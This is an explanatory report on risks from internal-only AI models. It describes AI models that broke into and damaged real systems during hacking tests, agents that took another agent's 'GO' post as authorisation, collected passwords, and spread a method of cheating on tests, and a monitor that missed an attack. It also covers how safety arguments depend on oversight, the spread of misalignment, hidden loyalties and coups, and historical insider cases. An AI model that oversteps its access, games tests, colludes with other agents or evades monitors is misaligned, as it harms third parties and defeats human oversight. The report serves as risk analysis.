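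METR acknowledges weaknesses in its exercise. A company could drop out without the public knowing at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information. Companies could also remove or anonymise such information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. No company could veto the public report, which METR counts as an improvement on earlier arrangements. Even so, readers can't tell whether one of the four companies was much closer to a serious problem than the others.

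### Anthropic's own incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. On 30 July Anthropic said that it had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and had found three incidents involving other organisations' real computer systems. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error in test environments built by an outside partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

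This search missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that had happened in January. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic describes the four cases in a later assessment:

- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.
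- **Claude Opus 4.7** confused its fictional target with a real company of a similar name. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- **An internal research model**, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, broke into several unrelated accounts. It stopped once it realised that they were real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

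The first three cases involved six runs, since Opus 4.7 attacked the same target in four of them. That is about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed in July. This rate is an average over many models and tasks, so it doesn't show how a model behaves in this kind of situation. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

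In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew this explanation for Mythos 5. When researchers reran the model from points within the incident and made it clearer that the systems were real, it kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model shown the same evidence without the history were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. It adds that the models worked alone, pursued only their assigned task and did not try to hide what they had done.

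The internal-only model behaved better than Mythos 5 in the original run, where it stopped its attack. It carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns, so its decision to stop was partly luck. But the most worrying transcript came from a model that outsiders can use, so it is hard to blame internal-only status in itself. As at OpenAI, the models were running without their usual hacking safeguards. Anthropic estimates that the filters on Fable 5, its public model, would have blocked all three cases it studied in depth.

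A similar incident took place outside any developer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, and that the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online.

All of these cases came from hacking exercises, where the developer has told the model to attack something. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude for a cyberattack. Its wider search gives that view some support because it included many tests unrelated to hacking, though tests are not ordinary use.

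### How Anthropic reached a rating of "low"

According to Axios, Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as its reason for raising its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August. The August report covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Model 2.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, sets out the long chain of reasoning behind the rating. Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. It could hold back effort on safety research or actively undermine that research. It could plant hidden flaws in code or poison the training data of later models. It could copy itself out of the company or run in secret inside it. It could also undermine other AI developers or the decisions of major governments.

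Anthropic then divides the misalignment that might lead down these paths into three kinds. For each kind, the company multiplies the chance that the misalignment exists, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm its defences would fail to stop.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm if it does | Share that defences miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since staff have seen it | Low | Low |
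| Unknown, severe, and present in many situations | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, and present only in certain situations | Low, as one rating with harm | Rated with chance | Low |

Most of these ratings depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", Anthropic's term for the ability to deliberately undermine its methods for evaluating and overseeing them. Years without catching a model in a plot are good evidence that there was no plot if models can't plan in secret, but very weak evidence if they can. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

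The evidence that models lack this ability comes largely from tests in which they do badly at hiding their reasoning and disguising their actions. Mowshowitz objects that a model with the ability might also recognise a test and deliberately underperform on it. He thinks models probably do lack the ability for now, but expects this to become less true. He also points to Anthropic's disclosure that it had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading during training, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to a grader.

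The incidents cast more doubt on the part of the argument about defences. Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would attempt harm many times, that some attempts would happen where monitors are looking, that monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then fix the problem. If monitors catch one attempt in ten, a model that tries 20 times has about an 88% chance of being caught at least once, so even poor monitoring looks adequate.

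That figure assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of being caught. When Anthropic later tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor missed the attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. A monitor that accepts this reasoning once will probably accept it again, so 20 attempts might be no easier to catch than one. The last step of the argument failed at OpenAI in June, when staff received an alert, traced it to the agents and decided not to stop the test.

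Mowshowitz asks why anyone should trust Anthropic to notice a misbehaving model when it had not noticed its models attacking real systems. He overstates by writing as if Claude had open internet access in all 141,006 runs, when Anthropic said only that Claude could have obtained it. His point still holds, because Anthropic found the attacks only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. He also finds it strange to expect defences to catch misalignment that is widespread and unknown, since it would be unknown only because the defences had missed it.

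His complaint that Anthropic neglects incidental harm also applies to the list of eight paths. He counts damage to OpenAI's training process among this summer's accidents, and ruling out eight plots does little to rule out an accident nobody imagined. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* also criticises the list, and interprets Anthropic's defence of it as amounting to a claim that the company tried hard to think of everything.

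The critics and Anthropic still nearly agree on the rating. According to Mowshowitz, the separate claims would add up to "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it was less certain of them than before. He agrees with "low" for much the same reason. The change in the rating therefore mostly reflects lower confidence in the argument and does not show that models had become worse.

### Misalignment that spreads after testing

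One of Anthropic's supporting claims is that a model is highly unlikely to misbehave in use if nothing similar appeared in training. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that this claim could soon become the weakest point in any risk report. A model might begin with mostly good motives and pass every test, but a few copies might then develop a dangerous goal during use, perhaps because someone gives them an unusually ambitious task. Those copies could pass the goal to others through shared code, notes or memory files. Later, a more capable copy might tamper with the instructions other copies receive.

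Redwood gives Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, as an example of a milder version. For a time, Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. The habit could spread because Grok's posts were public.

Researchers have worried for longer about a model that hides bad goals throughout its training, which would require it to avoid detection in nearly every test. A model whose bad goals appear only in use has nothing to hide during testing, so Redwood thinks less capable models could fail this way. It also expects ambitious, long-term goals to spread best, because a copy that has one has a reason to recruit other copies. Redwood considers the whole scenario quite unlikely for current models, which are still poor at stealth and long-term planning.

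OpenAI describes an agent that held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that the code could do real harm. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and ran the code. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the group. Testing one agent at a time would have missed this behaviour, because the pressure came from other agents.

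The parallel is limited, because a method of cheating on a test spread among the agents, which is far from the kind of lasting goal that worries Redwood. OpenAI also found earlier forms of the behaviour in its training records once it knew what to search for. A better search before the tests might have caught it, which gives some support to Anthropic's claim about training.

Redwood reviewed five companies' published risk assessments and found that only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview explicitly discussed the danger. Redwood largely agreed with Anthropic that there was no need to worry yet because the model could not carry out a long plan unnoticed, but it expects this to stop being true soon. It also doubts that a clean record from earlier models can replace that argument, because each new model is better at hacking and planning than its predecessors. Redwood wants Anthropic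 to add spread during use to its list of paths to catastrophe, and to stop assuming that a model's motives will be the same months after it is first put to use.

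## What harm could insiders do with an internal model?

No malicious person directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face. An insider who wanted to cause harm could start with the same kind of model, with the same filters missing, and direct it toward that goal. How dangerous that is depends on the insider's position, from junior engineer to chief executive.

### Two kinds of misuse

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argues that people use "misuse" for two dangers that need different remedies. In the first, weak actors become able to do far more damage, as when a model helps a terrorist make a pathogen. This matters most where attack is easier than defence, since otherwise the same models would help the defenders just as much. In the second, people who already have power use AI to gain much more of it. Shlegeris's examples include a government leader who uses AI to make a dictatorship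 permanent, and the chief executive of an AI company who uses it to become a dictator.

A developer can reduce the first danger by training its model to refuse harmful requests, or by removing dangerous knowledge from the training data. Neither measure does much to stop a chief executive who can ask for a version without those restrictions. Shlegeris complains that people often present work on the first danger as if it dealt with both.

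Keeping a model inside the company reduces the risk of misuse by outsiders, since nearly all of them lose access, but it may increase the risk of misuse by insiders. Outsiders who cannot reach a model also cannot use it to defend themselves or find out what it can do. The head of a company that sells its best model has roughly the same tool as the customers, while the head of a company with a strong internal-only model has one that nobody else has. The claim that internal use cuts misuse by orders of magnitude comes from counting the people with access, which is a sensible way to measure the risk from outsiders but a poor way to measure the risk from insiders.

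### An employee acting alone

Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence about insiders by means, motive and opportunity, as METR did for AI agents. An insider's means are their own skills and resources plus whatever the internal model adds. Delaney and colleagues want developers to measure how much more the internal model helps than public models do, because it adds nothing for an employee who could get the same help from a public one.

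In biology, the added risk from an internal model may come mostly from its missing filters. A helpful-only version could help an employee cause harm even if it were no more capable than the public model, because it would answer questions the public model refuses. The employee would still need materials, a laboratory and practical skill.

Hacking is different because an agent can carry out the attack itself. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got into another company's servers without being asked. An employee who wanted such an attack might need to do little more than describe it.

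The employee's opportunity depends on the kind of access:

- **Permission to send prompts** lets an employee ask for help, subject to whatever refusal training that version of the model still has.
- **Permission to fine-tune**, meaning to train the model further, lets an employee train the refusals away.
- **Access to the weights** lets an employee copy the model and run it where the company keeps no logs. Delaney and colleagues include the weights of retired models here, since these can still be highly capable.

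Shlegeris thinks AI research is the most dangerous job to give an early scheming model (one that hides bad aims), because the model could use its access to weights and computing power to run copies of itself that nobody monitors. A person with the same access could also run unmonitored copies of the model.

A lone employee misusing an internal model might go unnoticed, since monitors built to catch a misbehaving model may not flag one that is doing what its user asks. Colleagues might notice odd behaviour, and a security team might notice odd patterns of use if the company logged every exchange and searched the logs. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report whether they keep and search such logs, and how many people can use versions with reduced filters. They also ask whether internal models refuse clearly harmful requests from authorised staff, since such refusals would leave a company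 fewer versions to guard closely.

How many employees would try to cause such harm is a separate question, and laboratories that handle pathogens or nuclear weapons offer better evidence on it than AI companies do.

### An employee working for a foreign state

If an employee with access to the model works for a state, the state can supply most of what they would lack alone, including money, laboratories, engineers and patience. What the employee could take or alter then matters more than what they could do with the model themselves.

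The weights are the obvious thing for an insider to steal. A state that obtained them could remove the refusal training, run the model without monitoring and use it to speed up its own AI research. Delaney and colleagues point out that stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing a public one, and may be harder. But the reward is greater, because a state may be able to use a public model through an ordinary account, which it can't do with an internal one. They also suggest that developers may become reluctant to sell models that speed up AI research, for fear of helping competitors, which would make those models more attractive to thieves. Keeping a model internal could therefore increase the number of attempts by insiders to steal it for a state.

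The employee could instead corrupt the data or code the company uses to build its next model. An investigator who found the damage might struggle to tell whether a person or a misaligned model had caused it, especially if the person had used a model to do the work. A company that wrongly blamed the model would retrain it and leave the employee in place.

Delaney and colleagues think that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk of insider misuse, and that foreign agents are particularly hard to catch. In February 2026 Anthropic said that sophisticated insiders were outside the scope of the security standard it was then applying, and that defending against them would take more investment than it had yet made. That admission weakens the premise that companies can make insider misuse negligible by selecting and monitoring their staff.

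### The cases of Linwei Ding and Xuechen Li

The best-documented insider theft from an AI developer was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described the chips, networking equipment and software Google uses to train and run large models. During those months, Ding discussed a senior post at a young Chinese technology company and then began founding another company. Ding pitched investors an AI supercomputer based on a modified copy of Google's designs. Ding moved the files to a personal computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

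On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but left the trade secret convictions in place. He ruled that there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

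Ding, a former Google engineer, was sentenced on 1 September to one year in prison minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release, for stealing AI trade secrets (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. The US State Department has also sanctioned Ding's business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

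Ding is therefore not a proven case of an employee working for a foreign state. The defence maintained that the documents were personal notes, and The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded them to anybody. The case still raises doubts about relying on companies to watch their staff. Ding kept uploading files for about eleven months, and prosecutors did not bring charges until March 2024. The judge considered the theft feeble, and a competent spy would presumably be harder to catch.

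Elon Musk's company xAI alleges that Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer there, uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account around the time of accepting a job at OpenAI. Li denies wrongdoing, and the case still rests on allegations. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (September 2025) reported that Li also faced a criminal investigation. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* recounts that a court temporarily barred Li from taking any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed the deletion of its confidential material, and that OpenAI withdrew its offer.

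xAI also sued OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit for good in June 2026, finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to disclose secrets or that its engineers knew Li might have done so. xAI's separate suit against Li was still open at that point, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

The dispute with OpenAI ended before the court had to decide how to prove that a rival had used stolen material. Beck Reed Riden think such proof may be impossible without deep access to the rival's systems, because even a model's makers cannot easily trace one of its abilities to a particular piece of code. In an earlier dispute over self-driving cars, a court inferred copying partly because the rival demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after the employee left. Fast progress is weaker evidence of copying in AI, where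 companies release new capabilities all the time. So a developer may know that its files were taken but never find out what a rival did with them.

Both cases involve documents or code, not harm done with a model. Prosecutors and xAI also describe largely commercial motives, so the cases provide little evidence of how often employees would attempt something catastrophic.

Nobody has publicly documented a case in which an insider used an internal model to cause serious harm. The nearest known event is the breach in which contractors obtained a key to Anthropic's models, which counts as a breach because of the access itself. The lack of documented cases is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders would have little chance of seeing one. A company has much more reason to sue over stolen trade secrets than to announce that an employee asked its model for help with a weapon. Even Delaney and colleagues,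 who want more reporting, recommend that developers describe their defences against insiders only in a confidential annex for regulators, because a public description could guide a malicious employee.

### The people in charge

Executives could misuse an internal model without stealing it or evading anyone, because they can approve their own access, ask for a helpful-only version and decide what the monitors look for. The public may not know that the model exists, which could leave only employees, the board and perhaps a government agency to notice misuse.

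*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, April 2025) examines the worst case, arguing that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Davidson discussed the paper that August with Filan (2025) in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The paper describes three ways this could happen.

Leaders could replace staff with AI that is loyal only to them. This applies most directly to heads of state and military commanders, who depend on officials and soldiers to carry out orders. It also applies to a company whose models already do much of the coding, because the models can build things that engineers might have refused to build.

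Leaders of an AI project could also train hidden loyalties into a model. The model would behave normally in tests and in ordinary use, then act for whoever it was loyal to when it had the chance. The danger grows if the model later writes code for the armed forces or controls their equipment. If it helps train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

Insider tampering is much easier to spot in a public product than in an internal model. In a mild example from May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed almost at once because Grok was answering them in public. Changing a chatbot's instructions is also far cruder than training a model to have a hidden loyalty.

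The third way is exclusive access. A few senior people could have sole use of a model with superhuman ability in hacking, weapons design, persuasion or strategy, and could use it to build up their power until nobody could stop them. This risk is the most closely tied to internal-only models, because keeping a model inside the company makes access to it exclusive. Davidson and colleagues therefore want AI projects to share their strongest systems with several independent parties. They also want projects to set rules against misuse and audit models for secret loyalties.

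Stix and colleagues raise a similar concern based on the economics of AI research. The leading company can use its models to extend its lead, and may sell less of its best work to protect that lead. They fear this could let a company accumulate power without constraint or detection, and eventually disrupt democratic institutions.

### What a small group still needs

Today a small group that wants to seize power needs many other people to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, but the attempt collapsed within days after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building. Plots also fail earlier, when someone involved reveals them.

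Some simple arithmetic shows why numbers matter. Suppose that each person a plot needs has the same independent chance of refusing and telling someone. These figures are invented:

| People the plot needs | Chance that nobody talks, if each has a 1% chance of talking | Chance that nobody talks, if each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% |
| 200 | 13% | 0.004% |

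A plot that needs 200 people would almost certainly leak, but if AI does the work of all but five of them, it probably stays secret. This estimate assumes that people decide independently whether to leak, but real people don't. Leaders choose accomplices for their loyalty, which makes a leak less likely, while one person's refusal often encourages others, which makes a leak more likely.

Thousands of AI agents would not restore the check that 195 people provided, because copies of a model have the same weights and will tend to agree or refuse together. In the table they count as roughly one extra participant, and the plotters can test the model in advance and retrain it if it refuses.

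Refusal training therefore has some value even against a chief executive. If the ordinary version of a model would refuse to help overthrow a government, the executive would need a helpful-only version, and a company can require several people to approve access to one. The executive would then need other people's consent again, although one with enough authority might change the rule or replace the approvers.

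A company's leaders probably could not use an internal model to take over a country soon. They have no army, and their lead over the public, about four months at most with the Mythos models, would give them little advantage unless AI sped up research so much that the lead kept growing. Rivals and governments would probably notice some of that growth, but whether they noticed in time would depend on how much the company told them.

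Leaders could also gain power by less dramatic means. An executive could use an internal model to outmanoeuvre regulators and competitors, and a government that took control of the model could use it to watch dissidents. People in power already do these things, and a much better tool would let them do more. Neither refusal training nor security against insiders offers much protection, because the users are authorised and each request may look unremarkable.

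### How insider misuse and misalignment mix

Hidden loyalties are hard to classify as either misuse or misalignment. A model that secretly serves one executive is misaligned, because its users and most of the company would reject its aims, but a person planted those aims on purpose. Anthropic doubts that anyone would engineer misalignment to cause a catastrophe, but this is little reassurance here, because someone could plant a hidden loyalty simply to gain power, which is a much more common motive.

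Misuse by leaders could also make misalignment more dangerous. A person using AI to attempt a coup has to trust it, because asking many people to check its work would reveal the plot. A model with aims of its own would then have wide permissions and almost no oversight during the attempt.

The argument that misalignment is the main internal risk is strongest when the potential misusers are employees acting alone. There are few of them, most could not do catastrophic harm even with a model's help, and a company can restrict their access. The argument is weaker when an employee is working for a state, because keeping the model internal makes that employee's access more valuable.

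The argument may be right about which risk limits a model's use but still mislead about the danger from a company's leaders. Leaders who were misusing a model would not want to restrict it. Misalignment could then be the only risk that ever limited the model's use, even if the leaders' misuse were the greater danger.

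## What do biodefence and nuclear weapons laboratories show about insiders?

Governments have let selected people handle nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens for about eighty years, and a few have abused their access. The argument that misalignment is the main internal risk assumes that insiders rarely attempt serious harm and that employers can spot the ones who will. These cases are the best available evidence on both assumptions.

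### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted at least five envelopes of powdered anthrax spores to two US senators and news organisations in New York and Florida. The spores killed five people and made 17 others ill. About 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and the Postal Service closed two large sorting centres, one of them for more than three years.

FBI agents and postal inspectors investigated the 2001 anthrax letters for seven years and concluded that Bruce Ivins had acted alone, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years. Genetic tests led the investigators to a flask of spores that he had made in 1997 and looked after ever since. He had spent long evenings alone in the laboratory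 just before each mailing and could not explain why. His vaccine programme was close to failure that summer, and the attacks revived it. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the FBI's laboratory work at the bureau's request. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports the conclusion of the council's committee that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The spores in the letters shared genetic features with those in the flask, as the FBI had said, but the investigators had not properly explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising twice. The flask also could not have been the immediate source, because somebody would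 have had to grow a new batch from it. The committee made no finding on Ivins's guilt.

The rest of the case depended heavily on ruling out everyone else with access to the flask or to samples from it, as many as 419 people. *Secret Reports* (Gordon and Engelberg, 2011) describes two security reviews from 2002 that make this elimination look less reliable. The laboratory's personnel database omitted 213 employees and still listed 80 who had left. Any researcher, aide or temporary worker could have walked out with a few drops of anthrax, enough to grow more. The FBI had also publicly pursued another former researcher at the laboratory, Steven Hatfill, before its genetic work led it to exclude him.

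Ivins probably sent the anthrax letters. If he didn't, the most likely culprit is another insider, because very few people outside such laboratories could have obtained this strain and made so pure a powder. The doubt about his guilt therefore matters less when counting insider attacks than it would in court.

He may not have meant to kill anyone. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, think he mainly wanted to renew interest in the danger of anthrax, and that many more people would have died if he had wanted to kill. Companies that worry only about employees who want a catastrophe would overlook this motive. An AI researcher who thought the public was ignoring a danger might be tempted to stage a small disaster, and might misjudge its size.

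### The warning signs

In 2011, CBS News' *Panel* reported the findings of a court-authorised panel of experts, mostly psychiatrists, who had studied Ivins's medical records. Ivins already had a long history of mental illness when the Army hired him in 1980, and the panel thought this history would have kept him away from anthrax if anyone had known about it. He left it off his annual medical forms. But he had given background investigators the name of a psychiatrist he had seen about a year before he was hired, and had signed waivers that opened his records, yet nobody interviewed her or read the records.

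Other people knew that something was wrong with Ivins. In August 2000 he wrote to a former colleague about his "incredible paranoid, delusional thoughts", and the following March he told her that a therapist had wanted to have him jailed. A woman he had pursued obsessively since graduate school told investigators in early 2002 that she thought him unstable. The Army nevertheless granted him a security clearance in September 2004, and he kept his access to the strain used in the attacks until November 2007. In his last months at work, colleagues saw him with a black eye from a drunken fall and did not report it.

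The panel had hindsight and sealed records that no employer would normally see. That partly excuses the colleagues, since many people have a bad year at work, but not the investigators, who had the psychiatrist's name on a form.

### Three nuclear cases

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled the Nazis to Britain in 1933. According to *What's the Context?* (2020), a post on the British government's history blog, he received clearance for the British atomic bomb project in 1941 and joined the American one in 1943. He worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union out of political conviction.

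Neither country's vetting caught Fuchs. American codebreakers found him years later, when they read Soviet messages describing a source who matched him. A British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison in March 1950. According to the UK's National Archives, his conviction rested entirely on his own confession because the investigation had produced no evidence of spying.

Wen Ho Lee, a scientist in the Los Alamos division that designs thermonuclear weapons, copied a huge amount of classified weapons data to an unclassified computer and then to ten portable tapes. His motive is still in dispute. The FBI first investigated him over the loss of secrets about the W-88 warhead but never found evidence that he was involved, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). The energy secretary dismissed him in 1999 for security violations, and investigators discovered the copying only afterwards.

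Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI Director Louis Freeh gave Congress the government's view of the case in *Statement for the Record* (Reno and Freeh, 2000). They said Lee had copied the equivalent of 400,000 pages in nearly 40 hours over 70 days, and had to override features of the system designed to prevent accidental transfers. They also said that seven of the tapes were missing and that Lee had admitted making further copies.

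The government kept Lee in solitary confinement for nine months on 59 charges, then accepted a guilty plea to one. ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea* reported that the judge apologised to him for his treatment and that experts had testified most of the information was already known. Lee said he wanted a backup to make consulting work easier after he left. Nobody has proved that he gave the data to anyone. Whatever he intended, the laboratory missed 70 days of copying, and the government then damaged its case by overstating it.

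Leonid Smirnov had a more ordinary motive. He was a chemical engineer at the Luch plant near Moscow, which worked with highly enriched uranium, the kind used in bombs. In 1992 inflation wiped out the value of his wages. He read a newspaper article about a uranium theft, decided to copy it, and stopped stealing when he thought he had about as much as the thieves in the article. In a 1996 Frontline interview, mistitled *Yuri Smirnov*, he said he had hoped to make at most $500, two years' salary. He wanted a new refrigerator and a gas stove.

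Smirnov took 50 to 70 grams of uranium at a time while his colleagues were out smoking, put it in his pocket and kept it in a jar on his balcony. In *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, Noelle Camp of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States counts 25 to 30 such thefts and explains why the plant didn't notice them. Its accounts allowed for 3% of the material to disappear in processing, and Smirnov took only 1%. He knew the allowance because his job was to weigh and record the uranium. The exits had no radiation detectors, and no rule required a second person in the room.

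Smirnov collected 1,538 grams in all. The police found it by accident when he was waiting for a train beside neighbours who had stolen batteries from their factory. He received three years' probation.

Outsiders or luck, rather than their laboratories' precautions, exposed all three men. This is a reason to suspect that other cases went undetected, although nobody can say how many.

### Bunn and Sagan's ten mistakes

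Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, collected failures from nuclear sites, armies, intelligence agencies and banks. They drew ten lessons, each warning managers against a comfortable assumption.

| What managers assume | What happened |
|---|---|
| Serious insider problems happen elsewhere | India's prime minister Indira Gandhi kept Sikh bodyguards after a crackdown on Sikh separatists, and two of them killed her in 1984 |
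| Background checks solve the problem | Smirnov had been a trusted employee for many years |
| Colleagues will act on warning signs | US Army major Nidal Hasan openly defended suicide bombers for years before killing 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009 |
| Insiders do not conspire | A group at a Russian weapons plant tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1998 |
| One good safeguard is enough | Researchers defeated all 120 types of tamper-evident seal they studied, in about five minutes each on average |
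| Culture and morale do not matter | Guards ignored alarms in 2012 while an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters reached a US uranium store |
| Insiders cannot get round the safeguards | FBI analyst Robert Hanssen searched the bureau's database for his own name while spying for Russia |
| Staff follow security rules | Managers at the same US uranium site had told guards about mock attacks up to three weeks ahead |
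| Only malicious people are dangerous | CIA director John Deutch handled secrets on an insecure computer connected to the internet |
| Prevention is enough | The operators of Japan's Fukushima plant barely prepared for a severe accident, which they thought practically unthinkable |

In one study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97% had shown warning signs beforehand that worried a supervisor or colleague, and 92% of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal or demotion.

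Those figures make prediction look easier than it is, because the study included only people who went on to attack. Suppose that 5% of employees do something worrying in a given year, 1 in 40,000 attempts an attack, and 97% of attackers give signs first. Only about 1 in 2,000 of the employees who did something worrying would then be an attacker. A manager who dismisses a warning sign will nearly always be right, which is probably part of why managers do it.

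Bunn and Sagan's advice on conspiracies matters for any AI company that relies on two people to approve sensitive access. In one database, about a tenth of insider crimes involved several insiders. The second person may also be acting under duress. Thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast in 2004, apparently by holding the families of the two managers who could open the vault together. (A court later acquitted one of the managers of helping them.)

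The guide is a collection of failures, so it doesn't show how often good practice works. Bunn and Sagan think serious insider incidents at nuclear sites may well be rare, but they argue that most nuclear organisations underestimate the danger, partly out of pride. An organisation that regards its staff as a carefully screened elite has every reason to praise their loyalty, and its managers may come to believe the praise. AI developers seem at least as prone to this as weapons laboratories.

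### What the reliability programmes check

The US Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program covers the service members and civilians who handle, guard or control nuclear weapons. Before certifying someone, officials review the person's security investigation, medical history and personnel file, and interview them. For as long as the person holds the post, supervisors, colleagues and doctors must report anything that casts doubt on their reliability. Officials traditionally repeated the full security investigation every five years. Between the mid-1970s and 1990, the programme removed roughly 3–5% of its people each year, often for drug use, drinking or poor conduct.

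The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program applies to people who work with bomb-grade material or assembled weapons at its laboratories and plants. It recertifies them every year, after a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, an interview with a psychologist and a security review. They also take a written psychological test every third year and random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year. A supervisor with a concern about someone must immediately take that person off the work while others look into it. The department does not seem to publish regular figures on how many people it removes.

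Access to the most dangerous pathogens requires a lighter check. The FBI searches criminal, immigration and other records, and the law bars certain groups, including convicted felons and people whom a court has committed to a mental institution. Approval generally lasts three years. The FBI refuses very few applicants, probably well under 1%. Since 2013, laboratories that hold the highest-risk agents, including anthrax, have also had to assess each person's suitability before and during access.

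The Army went further with its own staff. Gordon and Engelberg report that it tracked its stocks of germs more closely from 2003 and came to require regular medical, mental health and behavioural screening at Ivins's old laboratory, including checks on prescription drugs.

A records search would probably have cleared Ivins in 2001, because most of the evidence against him was in psychiatrists' notes. A medical review would have been more likely to flag him, provided that someone contacted his psychiatrist.

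The removal figures are a poor guide to how many attacks these programmes prevent. If the Pentagon certified 100,000 people and removed 4% of them, it would take 4,000 people off nuclear duties each year. Even at 1 attempt per 40,000 people, only two or three of the 100,000 would have attempted an attack. Nearly all the people removed would therefore not have done so, although there are other reasons to remove someone, such as a guard being drunk. To match this rate, a company with 2,000 users of an internal model would have to withdraw access from 80 of them a year.

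### How often do insiders attack?

In the invented example used earlier, insider misuse and misalignment pose equal risk when 1 in 40,000 people with access attempts serious harm each year and a fifth of attempts succeed. That is one successful attack a year for every 200,000 people with access. Successes are easier to compare than attempts, because failed attempts often go unrecorded.

The historical rate is the number of attacks divided by person-years, which is the number of people with access multiplied by the years they had it. The rate depends greatly on who is counted.

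| People counted | Serious acts | Person-years | Rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with possible access to Ivins's spores, October 1997 to October 2001 | 1 | 419 × 4 = 1,676 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Everyone approved to handle dangerous pathogens in the US, 2001 to 2026 | 1 | 10,000 × 25 = 250,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Only the tenth of them with the skill to make the powder | 1 | 1,000 × 25 = 25,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
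| Staff of wartime Los Alamos, counting spies | 4 | 3,000 × 2.5 = 7,500 | 1 in 1,900 |

The 419 is the sum of three Department of Justice figures: 131 people who could enter the secure laboratories in one Army building, 246 in another, and 42 at a commercial laboratory that held some of the spores. Some people may be counted twice. The other headcounts are rounded guesses. The number of approved pathogen workers has probably ranged from about 8,000 to 15,000 since the checks began. The four spies are Fuchs and three other Los Alamos workers whom historians have since identified as Soviet sources.

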